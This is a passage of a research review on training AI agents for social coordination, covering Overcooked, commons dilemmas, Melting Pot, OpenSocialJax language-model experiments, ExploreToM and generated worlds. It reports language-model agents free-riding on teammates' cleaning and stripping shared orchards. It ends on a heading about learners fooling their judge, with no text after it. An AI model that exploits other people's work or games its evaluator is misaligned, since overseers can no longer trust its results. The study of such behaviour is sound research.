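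To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind, the researchers paired separately trained agents and recorded the situations they got into. They then trained agents by self-play again, starting each game from one of these situations. The agents still practised only with themselves, so they couldn't develop a shared convention with anyone else. Their average scores with strangers rose sharply in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play had struggled:

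| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, strangers | New starting situations, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Much of the difficulty of working with strangers in Overcooked therefore came from being in unfamiliar situations. This could also explain CEC's success, because an agent trained in a vast number of kitchens has met so many situations that a stranger rarely puts it in a new one.

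Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where familiarity wouldn't be enough. Only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the other has to work it out from what that cook does. In some of these kitchens, the cooks can't communicate directly, but both learn whether a delivered dish was right. Two strangers could use this feedback to agree on a code. The first cook puts an ingredient on the counter as a signal, and the second tries a recipe. If the dish is right, they both know what the signal means from then on.

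None of the tested methods managed this well. In the larger of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with unfamiliar ones, because wrong dishes lose points. Practice from new starting situations raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −12. Fictitious Co-Play had the highest score with unfamiliar partners, 23.

In another set of kitchens, the first cook can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it, so the second cook needs no code. Practice from new situations raised scores with strangers from 36 to 112 in the simpler of these kitchens, but only from 40 to 60 in the larger one. Wide experience therefore helps much more when a partner's actions mean the same thing whoever performs them than when their meaning depends on the partner.

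These tests didn't include CEC or the method with made-to-order partners, so those methods might do better. CEC agents can use what happened earlier in a game, and without that memory they couldn't learn even the game with the green squares. But they might be remembering only how the task was going, rather than what their partner did.

Jha and colleagues call the CEC agents' collision avoidance a general norm, but it looks more like a good habit. The agents learned it by playing only with themselves, so it can't reflect any knowledge of how partners differ. They also don't object when another agent barges through the kitchen, whereas the 3-year-olds who had learned to "dax" protested when a puppet did it wrong.

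A clearer test would change only what the partner knows. Suppose the learner can see the recipe and take a few seconds to show it to its partner. Before each game, the learner watches the partner either walk past the recipe board or come in by another door. A learner with a helpful habit would show the recipe every time, while one that keeps track of what its partner has seen would skip the demonstration when the partner already knows the recipe. As with the feint in hide-and-seek, one such test wouldn't be conclusive. The basic problem is the knowledge-access step on the theory-of-mind scale, which most children between 3 and 5 can already pass.

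## Do conflicts between private and common interest keep producing harder social problems?

The cooks in Overcooked share every reward, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other. Herders on a common pasture do gain by letting others hold back. Leibo and colleagues argue that conflicts like this could keep producing new social problems, because every solution needs upkeep and each person would rather leave the upkeep to someone else. The argument has three steps:

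1. A group can escape a social dilemma by creating an institution, such as fines for overgrazing.
2. Somebody has to run the institution, which takes effort, and everyone benefits whether or not they help. This is a second dilemma, which social scientists call the second-order free-rider problem.
3. The group can solve the second dilemma with another institution, such as penalties for people who fail to fine overgrazers. That institution also needs upkeep, which creates a third dilemma.

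Social dilemmas are said to have a "no-free-lunch" property, meaning that solving one creates another. For example, a village that hires watchmen must then find a way to make sure the watchmen do their job. If this is right, social dilemmas could give learning agents an autocurriculum, in which solving each problem produces the next.

### The argument in a five-player game

Suppose five players have one coin each and can put it in a common pot. The game doubles the pot and splits it equally. A player who contributes a coin gets back 0.4 of it, and so loses 0.6. Yet if all five contribute, each gains one coin.

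If Ann keeps her coin while the other four contribute, she gains 1.6 and they gain 0.6 each. A fine of 1 would cut Ann's gain to 0.6, less than the 1 she would have gained by contributing, so she would do better to contribute.

But fining takes effort. Suppose Ben, one of the contributors, fines Ann at a cost of 0.5. In the next round she contributes, and her coin brings Ben 0.4. He is 0.1 worse off than if he had ignored her, while the other three contributors gain 0.4 each without paying anything. If Ann keeps contributing, Ben will eventually recover his 0.5, but he would still have done better if someone else had fined her. If all four contributors wait for someone else to fine her, Ann keeps her coin.

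| Problem | What the group needs | What a player saves by refusing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Coins in the pot | 0.6 | Fine those who keep their coin |
| Second-order | Someone to fine free riders | 0.5 | Fine those who don't fine free riders |
| Third-order | Someone to fine those who don't fine | 0.5 | Fine them too, and so on |

The sequence could be endless without becoming more interesting. The payoffs don't get any harder after the second row, although players have to keep track of more. Ben can fine Ann if he knows that she kept her coin, but anyone who fines Ben for letting her off has to know that he saw her keep it and did nothing. A group might also cover every row with a single rule, such as "fine anyone who breaks a rule, including this one".

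### Ways off the ladder

Leibo and colleagues discuss three ways in which a group might avoid the higher-order dilemmas. One is that enforcement may take almost no effort once nearly everyone contributes, because there is hardly anyone left to fine. They reply that someone still has to keep watch. That may be easy on farmland, where neighbours can see one another's fields, but it takes a lot of effort for many shared resources.

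People could also punish together, so that nobody bears the whole burden. Leibo and colleagues object that models of collective punishment leave out the effort of organising it. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described real communities that put substantial resources into complicated arrangements for making punishment fair and effective.

The third way is to link reputations across activities. If Ann keeps her coin, her neighbours might refuse to help her mend her roof, so punishing her saves them effort. But the group then needs a reliable way to decide who deserves which reputation and to tell everyone, and cheats have a reason to fake a good one.

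These replies show that some cost always remains, but not that it is always large enough to cause a new problem. If watching Ann cost Ben 0.01 coins, a mild dislike of cheats would be enough to keep him watching, and the sequence would stop there. Leibo and colleagues list as open questions how to state the no-free-lunch property formally and what experiments could refute it.

People do reach at least the second problem. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that some societies without a state disapprove of members who fail to do their share of the punishing. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which punishment by fellow players sustained cooperation, and in which people chose to move to groups with sanctions.

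Even if a group keeps facing harder social problems, its members might not become cleverer, because a good institution can leave them with less to work out for themselves. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that when a group starts to regulate its members tightly, they often become simpler. Some social insects, for example, have specialised castes with smaller brains.

### Giving learning agents a sense of fairness

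Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tested learning agents in two video games that researchers still use. Five agents earn reward by eating apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and once the agents eat all the apples in a patch, none grow back there. Agents can fine one another with a beam.

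Agents that cared only about their own reward did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward, using a formula from behavioural economics:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the others. The α term acts like envy, because it takes away reward when others have more. The β term acts like guilt, because it takes away reward when the agent has more than others. They roughly match the two kinds of unequal offer that children learn to refuse at different ages. Rewards in the video games arrive at different moments, so the agents compared running totals that gradually faded.

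In the coin game, Ann gains 1.6 by keeping her coin, which is 1 more than each of the others gets, so guilt reduces her reward to 1.6 − β. If β is greater than 0.6, she does better by contributing, which solves the first dilemma without fines.

Envy works through punishment, and it motivates players to enforce the rules only when punishing costs them little. If Ben could fine Ann for free, he would bring her down to his own level and his envy would disappear. If the fine costs him something, he falls behind everyone else. Under the formula, within a single round, he fines her only if it costs less than α/(4(1 + α)), which is always below 0.25, however envious he is.

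In Cleanup, guilt improved cooperation but envy didn't. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. Hughes and colleagues explain that the envious agent fined others as they overharvested, and that learning agents connect an action with an immediate penalty more easily than with damage to the orchard that appears much later.

Hughes and colleagues call the punishment in their games costly, but Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) say in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that only the punished agent lost reward, and that the agents therefore never faced the second-order problem. Either way, Hughes and colleagues had built in the motive to enforce fairness, so the agents didn't have to work out how to get anyone to enforce it.

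### Norms that had to stop changing

Agents can also learn from one another what to punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent saw a record of all punishments and used it to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish what another agent has been doing. The agent then earned a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted that the group would punish, and lost twice as much for punishing when it didn't.

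One test game had red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster as it filled more of the patches, so the group did best by planting only one colour. But half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half got twice as much from green. All the agents also preferred eating to planting. Agents took on the colour of the berry they had last planted and often turned grey when they ate, so the others could recognise free riders.

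With the classifier and the bonus, groups usually settled on a main colour and earned more, even after subtracting the harm from punishment. They didn't punish more often in this game, so the gain came from whom they punished. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early in training and to punish those who planted nothing, the habit reinforced itself. Like the rules of "daxing", this norm was arbitrary, and the agents enforced it too.

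Groups that had settled on one berry colour changed little afterwards, even though those stuck with blue had an obvious next problem, which was how to replace a bad norm. The researchers had also frozen the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the classifiers keep learning in a version of Cleanup, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell, and they couldn't establish why. One possibility is that once free riding had disappeared, the agents saw no more examples of it being punished and forgot to punish it, so it came back. That would be a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, with the same problem returning instead of a harder one.

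### A second dilemma appears

Dong and colleagues come closest to showing this progression to harder social problems in learning agents. They began with a game for ten players, who could contribute to a common good, free-ride on it, or stay out and collect a fixed reward. Free riders displaced contributors, and then most players stayed out.

The researchers then added punishers, who contributed and also paid 0.35 to impose a penalty of 2 on a free rider. Let k be the cost of punishing and θⱼ the probability that player j free-rides. The difference between a player's incentive to punish and its incentive just to contribute is

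−k × Σ θⱼ (summing over all other players j).

This is negative as long as anyone might free-ride. It approaches zero as free riding becomes rare, which is the basis for the objection that enforcement is then only a small burden, but it never becomes positive. In this model, players stopped punishing and then stopped contributing, so cooperation collapsed from every starting point.

Cooperation could survive if punishers also penalised contributors who didn't punish, though only one of three training runs reached this outcome. This is the remedy in the second row of the coin-game table. But the researchers combined the two punishments into a single option, so a player couldn't punish free riders while sparing non-punishers, and the third-order dilemma could not arise.

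In Cleanup and Harvest, Dong and colleagues let agents reward or fine one another by giving up a tenth of the amount themselves. The agents began to cooperate, but then some stopped giving rewards and fines while still benefiting from those given by others, and the group's results rose and fell. To stabilise cooperation, the researchers added a training term that pushed agents with similar behaviour to give similar rewards and fines. After about 3.9 million steps, five agents in Cleanup had settled into a steady arrangement in which three ate apples and rewarded the two that cleaned.

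So a second dilemma appeared without anyone designing it, which is good evidence for the second step of the argument. The experiment doesn't support the third step, because the agents didn't solve the second dilemma themselves. The solution was part of their training and they couldn't opt out of it, so they didn't have to maintain it. Dong and colleagues count avoiding third-order dilemmas as an advantage of their method. Avoiding them is sensible if the aim is stable cooperation, but it also ends the autocurriculum. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that learning in models of social dilemmas typically ends in a fixed pattern or a cycle and doesn't keep producing anything new.

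Language models may not reach the second dilemma. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models played a public goods game in which they could pay to punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. Punishment didn't increase cooperation for models of any size tested. People who are punished for free riding often retaliate, but the models' punishments barely correlated with whether they had been punished in the previous round (between −0.13 and +0.12).

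### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced DeepMind's Melting Pot, which tests whether agents can handle social dilemmas with strangers. Agents first train together in a game such as Cleanup. They then play it with unfamiliar partners that researchers have trained for particular roles, such as cleaning only when others are cleaning. In some tests the agents are a minority and must adapt to the unfamiliar partners, and in others they are the majority. Training the partners by reinforcement learning saved much of the work of designing tests by hand, and the first version had about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the principle of testing agents in a familiar physical environment but a new social situation.

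The 2023 Melting Pot contest attracted more than 100 teams, of which 23 reached the final. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers tested the finalists in 51 hidden situations across four games. Eight teams beat the best existing agents, and some of these teams used hand-written rules instead of learning.

A high score was weak evidence of social skill. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores with the organisers' labels for what each situation required, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. The top entries were especially good in situations that required none of the seven abilities in the analysis. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at returning favours and following conventions. The winner used a policy written by hand for each game.

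The contest results are even less informative about enforcement. The labels "sanctioning" and "teaching" applied to exactly the same situations, so nobody can tell from the scores which of the two an agent was good at. Some labels also applied to only a few situations, which makes the estimates uncertain. Because the games stayed the same, contestants could also study them and program a solution.

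### OpenSocialJax

In October 2026, Guo, Fang and colleagues, including Leibo, took the opposite approach in *OpenSocialJax* and changed the rules of the games. They created versions of Cleanup and Harvest with tens of millions of hidden rule sets, so players could not know in advance how the world worked.

In OpenCleanup, the river contains waste in five colours and three shades. Agents make cleaning tools by picking up two basic tools in a particular order. The four basic tools give 16 ordered pairs, seven of which make a cleaning tool. Five of these cleaning tools each clear light waste of one colour, one turns dark waste into medium, and one turns medium waste into light. The seven jobs can be assigned to the 16 pairs in 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways.

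OpenHarvest has apples in five colours, which ripen in three stages and then rot. For each colour, one hidden order ranks the stages by reward, and another ranks them by how fast they let the tree regrow. Three stages can be ordered in six ways, so the ten orders give 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 rule sets. The map also changes in both games.

Eight language models played, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6. Each game had five agents, usually all running the same model. They played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and the researchers repeated this with three different rule sets per game. Agents could see only their surroundings and couldn't talk to one another, but they could keep notes from one trial to the next, including on what the others had done. Unlike XLand, OpenSocialJax therefore combines conflicts of interest with memory of past encounters.

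The models learned the rules of OpenCleanup quickly. In the first two trials, agents discovered nearly all the tools they would ever know, and almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first. But over the trials, fewer agents did most of the cleaning for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning how to make the tools. Guo and colleagues measured this with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. The number is 5 if all five agents clean equally, and 2.5 if one does 60% of the cleaning and the others do 10% each.

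A lower number may reflect a division of labour rather than free riding, so the researchers looked at how much the whole team cleaned. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 cleaned about as much as before and maintained their earnings, which suggests specialisation. Teams of four other models, including both versions of GPT-6, cleaned less and earned less. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without going near the river, while another copy cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

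In OpenHarvest, every team of every model ate the orchard bare before the trial ended. Knowing the rules made surprisingly little difference:

| Model | Payoffs known by the last trial | Apples eaten at their best-paying stage | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |

Claude's teams kept the orchard alive much longer than the other teams because they waited for apples to regrow. They did this best in the second trial. From the third trial on, experience led nearly all of Claude's agents to conclude that there was no point in holding back, since other agents would strip the trees anyway, and they cooperated less.

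### One cooperator among five

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in the same game. In OpenCleanup, Claude took on a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude's agent kept cleaning even after identifying another agent that never cleaned. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The models that cleaned least gained the most, while Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

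In OpenHarvest, Claude's agent stopped holding back apples when it was on a mixed team, writing, "Apples held back mostly go to others." The team stripped the orchard as fast as teams of the weaker models had, and Claude's advantage disappeared.

The incentives help to explain the difference. The researchers instructed copies of GPT-6-Luna to care either about the group or only about themselves, then measured what each kind earned in teams with different numbers of both. In OpenHarvest, selfish agents earned more than cooperative ones however many of the others cooperated. A lone cooperator in that game can't stop the other four agents from eating the apples. In OpenCleanup, a selfish agent with four cooperative teammates also earned more than it would have by cooperating. But a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in an entirely selfish team, because there are no apples unless someone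 cleans the river, and one agent can clean it for everyone.

With only three rule sets per game, small differences between models mean little. The exhaustion of the orchard is more convincing because it happened with all eight models. Guo and colleagues tested existing models without training any, and they describe training agents to adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge. The results therefore show how current models behave in these dilemmas, but not what an agent would learn from training in them.

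### New rules or new problems?

OpenCleanup's rule sets differ only in which pair of tools does which job. An agent that needs tools 2 and 0 to clear green waste faces the same choice between cleaning and eating as one that needs tools 3 and 1. The rules add the physical difficulty of exploring, but the social problem is the same as in the original Cleanup.

OpenHarvest's rules change the dilemma somewhat more. If an apple is worth most when overripe, an agent that waits for it risks losing it to a rival. If it is worth most when unripe, waiting has no advantage for the individual and everyone rushes to the trees. For each colour, there is also a one-in-three chance that the most valuable stage is the one that regrows fastest, in which case picking the most valuable apples does the least harm. Some orchards should therefore be easier to share than others. Guo and colleagues report the incentives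 only as averages over rule sets, so it is unclear how much they vary. But in every version, agents still have to choose between eating now and leaving something for later.

Varying the rules in this way mostly changes the physical setting of the same dilemma. A generator could vary the conflict itself by changing who gains from cheating. In the coin game, multiplying the pot by 4 instead of 2 would cut a contributor's loss from 0.6 to 0.2, and multiplying it by 6 would remove the dilemma. The generator could also change what a fine costs, who can see Ann keep her coin, and how often the same five people will meet again.

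These would still be first-order dilemmas, set by the generator. For the agents to create the next problem themselves, they need ways to make and run institutions, such as paying a watchman or voting him out. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* gives language models some of these, with managers, elections and punishments that can be more or less visible to the group. Agents can't punish one another in OpenCleanup, but in OpenHarvest they can zap a rival, which sends it away and freezes it for 12 steps. Claude's agent tried this on the model that was stripping the most trees and noted that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it," but it had no way to ask the other three to join in.

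## Can language models and learned world models generate richer social situations?

OpenSocialJax has tens of millions of rule sets, but agents can't call a meeting in any of them because nobody programmed that action. Most of the generators described so far can likewise only recombine parts that people wrote by hand. A language model can write new parts. For example, it might add to the sandcastle game an older cousin who promised the learner the bucket and then lent it to someone else. It could also write the code for the new game and judge whether the game differs enough from earlier ones to be worth learning.

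### Which tasks are worth learning?

A curriculum can keep giving an agent tasks of the right difficulty that teach it almost nothing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Scoring tasks by learnability doesn't solve this, because the agent may succeed at each new arrangement only some of the time, so each one still scores as learnable. *OMNI* therefore uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting.

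The method first scores each task by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has recently risen or fallen. Counting falls means the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting. The language model then gets a list of what the agent already does well and labels other tasks interesting or boring. The algorithm multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional video game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 useful tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

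| Method of choosing tasks | Tasks learned | Useful tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 | 3 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| Learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 |

The language model did almost as well as a perfect judge, but the boring tasks were easy to spot because the researchers had made them by changing a number or, in further tests, by joining two tasks together or renaming them. It would be harder to tell which conflicts between agents are instructive. The agent also had no opponents, since the researchers had removed the need to fight enemies. In another experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks, such as slicing a potato, for an agent alone in a simulated kitchen.

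### Writing the environment as well as the task

In *OMNI-EPIC*, the language model also writes the environment. The learner is a simulated robot, modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, that can drive, turn and jump. Each cycle has five steps:

1. A language model receives a few similar tasks from an archive, including some that the robot failed, and describes a new one in English.
2. A language model turns the description into code for the world, the reward and the end of the episode. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error messages and up to five attempts to fix it.
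3. Another call to a language model compares the task with its nearest relatives in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier one.
5. A generated test checks whether the robot succeeded. If so, the task joins the archive. If not, the model revises the environment, for instance by simplifying it, and the robot tries again. After too many failures, the task enters the archive as a failure.

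In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one. The curriculum adapted to the results. After the robot learned to cross one bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the generator combined the two, and the robot learned that too. When the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, the generator left the pushing out of later platform tasks.

Training is slow, so the researchers also ran 200 cycles without it, pretending that the robot learned everything. They published full descriptions of 14 of the resulting tasks, which they had picked to show the variety. Only four include anything that stands for a person or another player:

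- In a search-and-rescue task, the person to rescue is a box.
- A restaurant has customers in the form of cylinders, which come in, stay at a table for a while and leave.
- In a football match, the opponent first stands still and later chases the ball.
- In another football task, a teammate passes the ball after a fixed delay, and a goalkeeper slides from side to side.

The football opponent might add a little strategic difficulty. Otherwise, the robot faces moving obstacles, and customers don't get more annoyed after waiting half an hour for a table.

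The code can also leave out parts of the description. One of the 14 tasks takes place on a construction site, where a bulldozer is supposed to push piles of dirt around while an excavator swings its arm. In the code, the bulldozer is a box on a fixed path, the excavator is a sphere that moves in a circle, and there is no dirt. Social details such as a grudge would be even easier to leave out, because nobody watching the simulation would see that they were missing.

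Much of this comes from the simulator, which handles bodies and forces. *OMNI-EPIC* names the simulator as its main limitation and points out that Python code could in principle define any environment a computer can run. That would include one where agents bargain, gossip and keep promises. But a person or a model would still have to write the code that gives breaking a promise later consequences.

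### Stories that keep track of who knows what

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory of Mind*, instead programmed the rules for tracking characters' beliefs by hand and used a language model for the settings. Their system, ExploreToM, generates stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, move objects, change them or tell one another things. The program updates each character's beliefs after every action, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. It can also make a character watch in secret, or miss an event while looking at a phone.

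Suppose Anne and Beth are in a kitchen with an apple:

| Event | The apple is in | Anne thinks it is in | Beth thinks Anne thinks it is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story begins | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Anne leaves | Drawer | Drawer | Drawer |
| Beth moves the apple while Anne secretly watches | Fridge | Fridge | Drawer |

Anne will look in the fridge, but Beth expects her to look in the drawer. The program computes both answers, so no language model has to mark them. This matters because tests of this kind often contain mistakes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), for example, uses a corrected version of a benchmark in which other researchers had found errors.

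ExploreToM then searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It builds each story three actions at a time and gives each unfinished story s the score

f(s) = g(s) + 0.1 × (1 − q),

where g(s) is the share of questions the model answers correctly so far, and q is the share of random continuations that would meet the designers' requirements, such as having three characters and two rooms. Lower is better. If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly and half of the continuations qualify, the score is 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45, and the search extends that story before one that scores 0.80.

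ExploreToM is a kind of adversarial teacher, like the rule that always picked the impossible maze. It avoids impossible questions because the program has already worked out an answer to each one, but it may still pick questions that are too hard to learn from. The search added little difficulty, since writing many stories without it and keeping the hardest gave a set that was only 2 percentage points easier, although those stories were longer.

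On the hardest types of story, accuracy fell to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B and 9% for GPT-4o, but on a random sample of questions about stories designed to challenge them, the two models scored 57% and 61%. Many of their mistakes had little to do with reasoning about characters' beliefs. Some questions have the same answer whichever character they are about, so answering them only requires keeping track of the facts. GPT-4o got 37% of those right, compared with 58% of the questions where the characters' beliefs differed.

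Sclar and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 79,700 generated questions and tested it on five existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (score out of 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The two big gains came on benchmarks whose stories use the same kinds of actions as ExploreToM's, so the model may not have learned much that would help elsewhere. The researchers think text length explains the lack of progress on FANToM, whose texts are often more than three times as long as anything in the training set.

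They also found that random stories make poor training data. When they strung together simple actions at random, at least 78% of the stories had no question on which the characters' beliefs differed. Training worked best when every story had at least one such question. XLand had a similar problem because its random goals rarely brought players into conflict. In both cases, the designers had to search for social situations.

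Newer models do much better on simple tests of false belief. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to a character looking where she wrongly believed an object to be, while GPT-4o's answers were erratic. On *OmniToM* (2026), in which models have to spell out characters' beliefs, GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model, scored between 73 and 91 out of 100 across seven categories, and the smaller Gemma-3 27B scored between 42 and 74. But these tests don't search for a model's weak points as ExploreToM does, so their results don't show how many such a search would still find.

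Sclar and colleagues trained on one fixed batch of ExploreToM stories. Repeating the search after each round of training would turn the method into an autocurriculum. The characters also act without reasons, as the researchers acknowledge. Beth moves the apple because the search selected that action, but a child would want to know whether she was hiding it.

### Practice in conversation

In SOTOPIA, a collection of role-play scenarios, the characters have goals, and some have secrets. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) has a single language model play every part and learn from the results, as in self-play on language games. The model trains on about 3,200 samples, in which each character speaks up to five times. GPT-5 then scores each participant on seven criteria, including whether it achieved its goal (0 to 10), its effect on the relationship (−5 to 5), and whether it broke a social rule (−10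 to 0).

These conversations contain more of the social elements of childhood than any maze or obstacle course does. But the penalty for breaking a rule comes from a judge outside the conversation. Although the other character may also object, it loses nothing by staying silent, and the two never meet again, so it can't treat the rule-breaker coldly later.

Researchers disagree about what to reward. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) calls reward design a central obstacle. It argues that models learn too slowly from a single result at the end of a conversation, so it scores every remark on several dimensions. *SocialRL* (2026) objects that improving remarks one at a time misses how an early remark affects what happens later. An apology, for example, may achieve nothing until the other person has had time to calm down. Training of this general kind can help in new situations. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence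 in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), a small model did about 7% better than GPT-4o at achieving its goals in scenarios it had not been trained on.

Other projects have built more of the pieces that a social curriculum would need. *SocialArena* (2026) has 5,702 generated scenarios. Its pipeline combines features such as the setting's formality, adds ten random keywords to each scenario for variety, and ends with human review. But it is a test, so the scenarios don't change as a model improves. *CRAFT* (2025) uses a language model to write a curriculum of up to five stages for teams of robots, but the instructions forbid it to change the environment. An archive like OMNI-EPIC's could connect the two approaches by recording which conversations a learner handles well and using that record to write the next ones.

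### Worlds made one frame at a time

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts the next image from recent images and the player's action, so it can generate an environment without any code for its rules. Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model announced in August 2025 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), turns a written description into a world that a player can explore at 24 frames per second. The player can also type in changes, such as a storm or a new character.

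An agent can learn in such a world. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that practised in city scenes from Genie 3, with a Gemini model scoring its attempts. Its scores rose on most of the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most tasks in natural landscapes it had not trained in. One practice task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, where a child would also have to deal with a shopkeeper or a parent.

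A world model can also supply the levels for unsupervised environment design. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on recorded play, then let an automatic curriculum choose which imagined environments an agent practised in. The curriculum started with short episodes and moved on to longer, harder ones. The agent did well on new levels of the real games although it had trained only inside the model.

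The characters in these worlds are less promising as playmates. Genie 3 only predicts how the scene will look next, so even a figure that seems to be going somewhere has no reward or goal of its own that persists when it is off screen. The model's visual memory goes back about a minute, so a playmate couldn't respond to something from last week, or even from earlier in a long game. Its responses may also be inconsistent, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter list interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem.

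Google DeepMind's next model, introduced in October 2026, adds sound and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Gemini models now help to keep the simulation coherent, and users can still add characters by typing. Characters that speak and move naturally may be much more convincing, but these abilities don't give them goals or a memory of the player. Google acknowledges that objects and details can still drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

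That drift would spoil even a simple test of false belief. Suppose the learner hides a bucket behind the hedge while its playmate is indoors. The playmate's belief is false only if the bucket stays behind the hedge until she comes back. If the model has since moved the bucket or no longer represents it, there is no fact for her to be wrong about. ExploreToM, by contrast, keeps a perfect record of what everyone believes but has no world for the learner to play in.

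### Several players in one generated world

One way to get characters with goals is to let separate agents control them. *Agora-1* (Cameron, 2026) describes a world model from the company Odyssey that up to four people or AI agents can share. They play a deathmatch based on *GoldenEye*, a 1990s shooting game. One network learns how the game state, including each player's health and position, changes, and another draws the scene from each player's point of view. Because all players share one game state, two players see the same world even after losing sight of each other, which was difficult for earlier systems. *Streaming Multi-Agent Autoregressive Diffusion Model with World State Registers* (Mo, Li and colleagues) also describes a model that stores information about the shared world and each agent's status.

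The players in Agora-1 can pursue goals, and they can remember one another if their own software has a memory. The world model only has to compute what happens when one of them shoots. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the social challenge has to come from the players, because Agora-1 generates only the arena. Cameron calls the shared state "relatively simple" and describes training agents inside the model as a future possibility.

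In *The Era of Multi-Agent Imagined Experience*, Guzel (2026), who led the work on *Imagined Autocurricula* and is now at Odyssey, argues that the hardest part of a team's situation is the other agents. A procedural generator can make a map wider, but a world model has also learned how agents behave, so a teacher could use it to generate opponents that target a team's weaknesses or a teammate that does something unexpected.

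The argument is plausible, but it describes a research plan. Guzel lists keeping a shared world coherent and training against changing opponents among the unsolved problems. The examples are also mostly strategic. A rival who probes a team's formation is harder to beat, but she doesn't need to remember the team or care how it treats her. A model that learns behaviour from *GoldenEye* matches will also have many examples of ambushes but very few of social behaviour such as apologising. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Parker-Holder also sees social intelligence as the greatest potential of world models, but as a challenge that comes after more basic ones.

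### Stock situations

A language model that writes playground quarrels may keep writing the kinds most common in its training text. The bossy older child, the shy newcomer and the teacher who settles everything would appear again and again, and a learner could succeed by memorising how such scenes go. The learner might also pick up stereotypes, for example if the girl in the story always gives way.

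*OMNI-EPIC* offers some evidence of repetition, since its generator's output became significantly less varied when the researchers removed the archive of earlier tasks. They also can't rule out that some of the environments resemble ones in the training data. They argue that such environments would still be useful, say they couldn't find the same ones online, and suggest that a growing archive might push the generator beyond what people have written.

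The archive seems to help, but a new setting isn't necessarily a new social problem. Two pirates with one telescope face much the same problem as two children with one bucket. A better safeguard is to have a program decide the structure first, as ExploreToM does with beliefs. The program could set who knows what, who gains from cheating and who will meet again, and the language model would then add the characters and setting. Designers could also shuffle names and roles so that no kind of character always plays the same part. However, people have to program the structure, and Sclar and colleagues found that adding new kinds of action by hand takes time.

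### Can a learner or a generator fool the judge?

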